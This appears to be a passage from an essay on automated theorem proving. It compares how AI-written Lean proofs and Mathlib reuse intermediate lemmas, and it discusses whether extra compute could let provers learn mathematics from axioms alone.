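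There is also no bare-axiom run on a large budget. Poesia and colleagues, Ota and colleagues and Wernhard all worked on a small scale, so we can infer little from their results about what a bare-axiom prover could do with AlphaProof's budget.

### Repetition in AI-written proofs

If human organisation were essential, one might expect the strongest provers to organise their proofs as people do. To test this, Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics with Mathlib and two research projects that people had written in Lean. The 96 projects contain about 36,000 theorems.

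The comparison covers intermediate claims, which are small lemmas proved and used within a single proof. If a proof uses the same 20-step argument in three places, writing it out each time takes 60 steps. Proving it once as a claim takes 20 steps, plus one to name it and three to cite it, for a total of 24. If the proof uses the argument only once, making it a claim adds two steps.

Aryal's program measures how much of the possible saving each author obtained:

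1. It removes every intermediate claim, copying the claim's proof to each place that used it. This gives the proof's cut-free size.
2. It puts back only those of the author's claims that make the proof shorter.
3. Separately, it looks for every repeated argument in the cut-free proof and names those worth naming, whether or not the author did.
4. It compares the two savings on a logarithmic scale.

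Suppose the cut-free proof has 800 steps. The author's useful claims reduce it to 400, and naming every worthwhile repetition would reduce it to 200. The author has achieved one of two possible halvings, or 50% of the available compression. For a whole library, Aryal adds up the savings across its proofs before dividing.

| Source | All proofs | Proofs that call no automation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% |
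| Human research projects | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing, by Math Inc's Gauss | 14% | 33% |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison because it excludes proof steps that Lean generates automatically. Some Lean commands find small proofs, for example in arithmetic, and write every step into the finished proof. These steps are very repetitive, but an author can't turn the repeated parts into a named lemma. OpenAI's proofs call such commands 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Mathlib's, so counting the generated steps makes OpenAI's proofs look worse organised than they are.

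Length and polish don't seem to explain the rest of the gap. Aryal grouped proofs by their cut-free size, and Mathlib achieved more of the available compression in every group of 30 steps or more. The human research projects did about as well as Mathlib once Aryal set automation aside, even though they were written to reach particular results, while Mathlib's contributors review and tidy each other's proofs.

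Aryal also checked the program against theorems of proof theory. According to one, removing a claim can create a new claim to remove only if the original claim contains an implication. At first, more than half of the relevant proofs in Mathlib seemed to violate this theorem, because the program had missed implications hidden inside definitions. After several corrections, it found no violations.

Intermediate claims make 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer, compared with 13% of Mathlib's and 26% of those in the human research projects. Most of the extra length comes from claims used only once. Such a claim might still have helped the model find the proof by splitting a hard goal into easier ones, but the measure doesn't account for that.

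### What the percentages leave out

The figures of 31% for OpenAI's proofs and 73% for Mathlib's exaggerate the difference because they are shares of the possible saving. On average, useful claims shorten a Mathlib proof by about 2.0%, out of a possible 2.7%, and an OpenAI proof by about 2.4%, out of a possible 7.7%. OpenAI's model therefore saves slightly more than people do, but it also leaves far more unsaved because its proofs contain more repetition to begin with.

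The measure also counts only exact repetitions, so it does not count the generalisation when a mathematician proves something for every n and then uses it for n = 3 and n = 7.

Aryal's main figures concern claims within a single proof, but lemmas that a project states separately and cites from several proofs are closer to what a library contains. When Aryal expanded these lemmas, the typical project roughly doubled in size in Mathlib and nearly tripled in OpenAI's collection. The difference was not statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that the AI organises such lemmas less well than people do.

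OpenAI's proofs also compile against Mathlib, so they can cite its lemmas without proving them again. The savings measured in Mathlib come from such citations and are vastly larger than a saving of a few per cent within a proof. Aryal's results suggest that a strong prover can repeat itself and still succeed, probably because it can handle the extra steps, but not that it could do without a deep library of lemmas.

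### Would more compute close the gap?

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, and its success is the main reason to hope that a program could learn mathematics from axioms alone. David McAllester asked whether this was possible in *MathZero* (2020). McAllester argued that such a program would need an objective to replace winning, and proposed classification, which means working out when two objects have the same structure. Two finite sets, for instance, have the same structure if one can pair off their elements. Classifying finite sets this way produces the natural numbers, so nobody has to tell the program that numbers are interesting.

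In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue that AI will learn mainly from its own experience, because human data limits it to what people already know. They cite AlphaProof as an early example. AlphaProof learned mostly from its own proofs, but it started with Mathlib and a million human-written problems, so it doesn't show that experience alone would have been enough.

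h1 invites a similar argument. Its developers appeal to Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which use more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. They found that a simple loop usually matches elaborate, human-designed procedures for planning a proof and dividing it into lemmas, as long as it uses the same model and a comparable budget. This is good evidence against prescribing how a model should work. It says nothing about taking away the mathematics that the model has learned.

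Poesia and colleagues look forward to "a completely compute-bound, self-improving agent" that discovers deep theories from axioms, but they don't expect running Minimo for longer to produce one. They say Minimo would first have to store its own theorems and learn, without human proofs, which of them to consider at each step.

A rough calculation suggests that a prover that has to start from the axioms every time gains very little depth from extra computing time. If Minimo had 25,000 times as much computing time, matching AlphaProof, and its network could narrow each step down to two plausible choices, it could find proofs about 14 steps longer, because each extra step doubles the search. With five plausible choices, the gain would be about six steps. The calculation ignores the fact that the network would also improve with practice.

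Others doubt that computing time would be enough, even for a prover with a growing library. Aksenov and colleagues propose guiding the search with a measure such as compression, and Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a program may need to understand people first. The undirected searches by Wernhard and by Gromov and Evdokimov support this doubt, because more computing time would mostly have produced more theorems that nobody had recorded.

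These positions are fairly close, since McAllester's classification problem and Aksenov and colleagues' compression score are both forms of guidance that don't require a human library. The disagreement is over whether an objective that can be written in a few lines would lead a program to useful mathematics, or whether the program would score well by producing clutter. STP's results are a reason for caution, because its objective was simple and its conjectures were concentrated in a few topics, even though its model had already learned a great deal of human mathematics.
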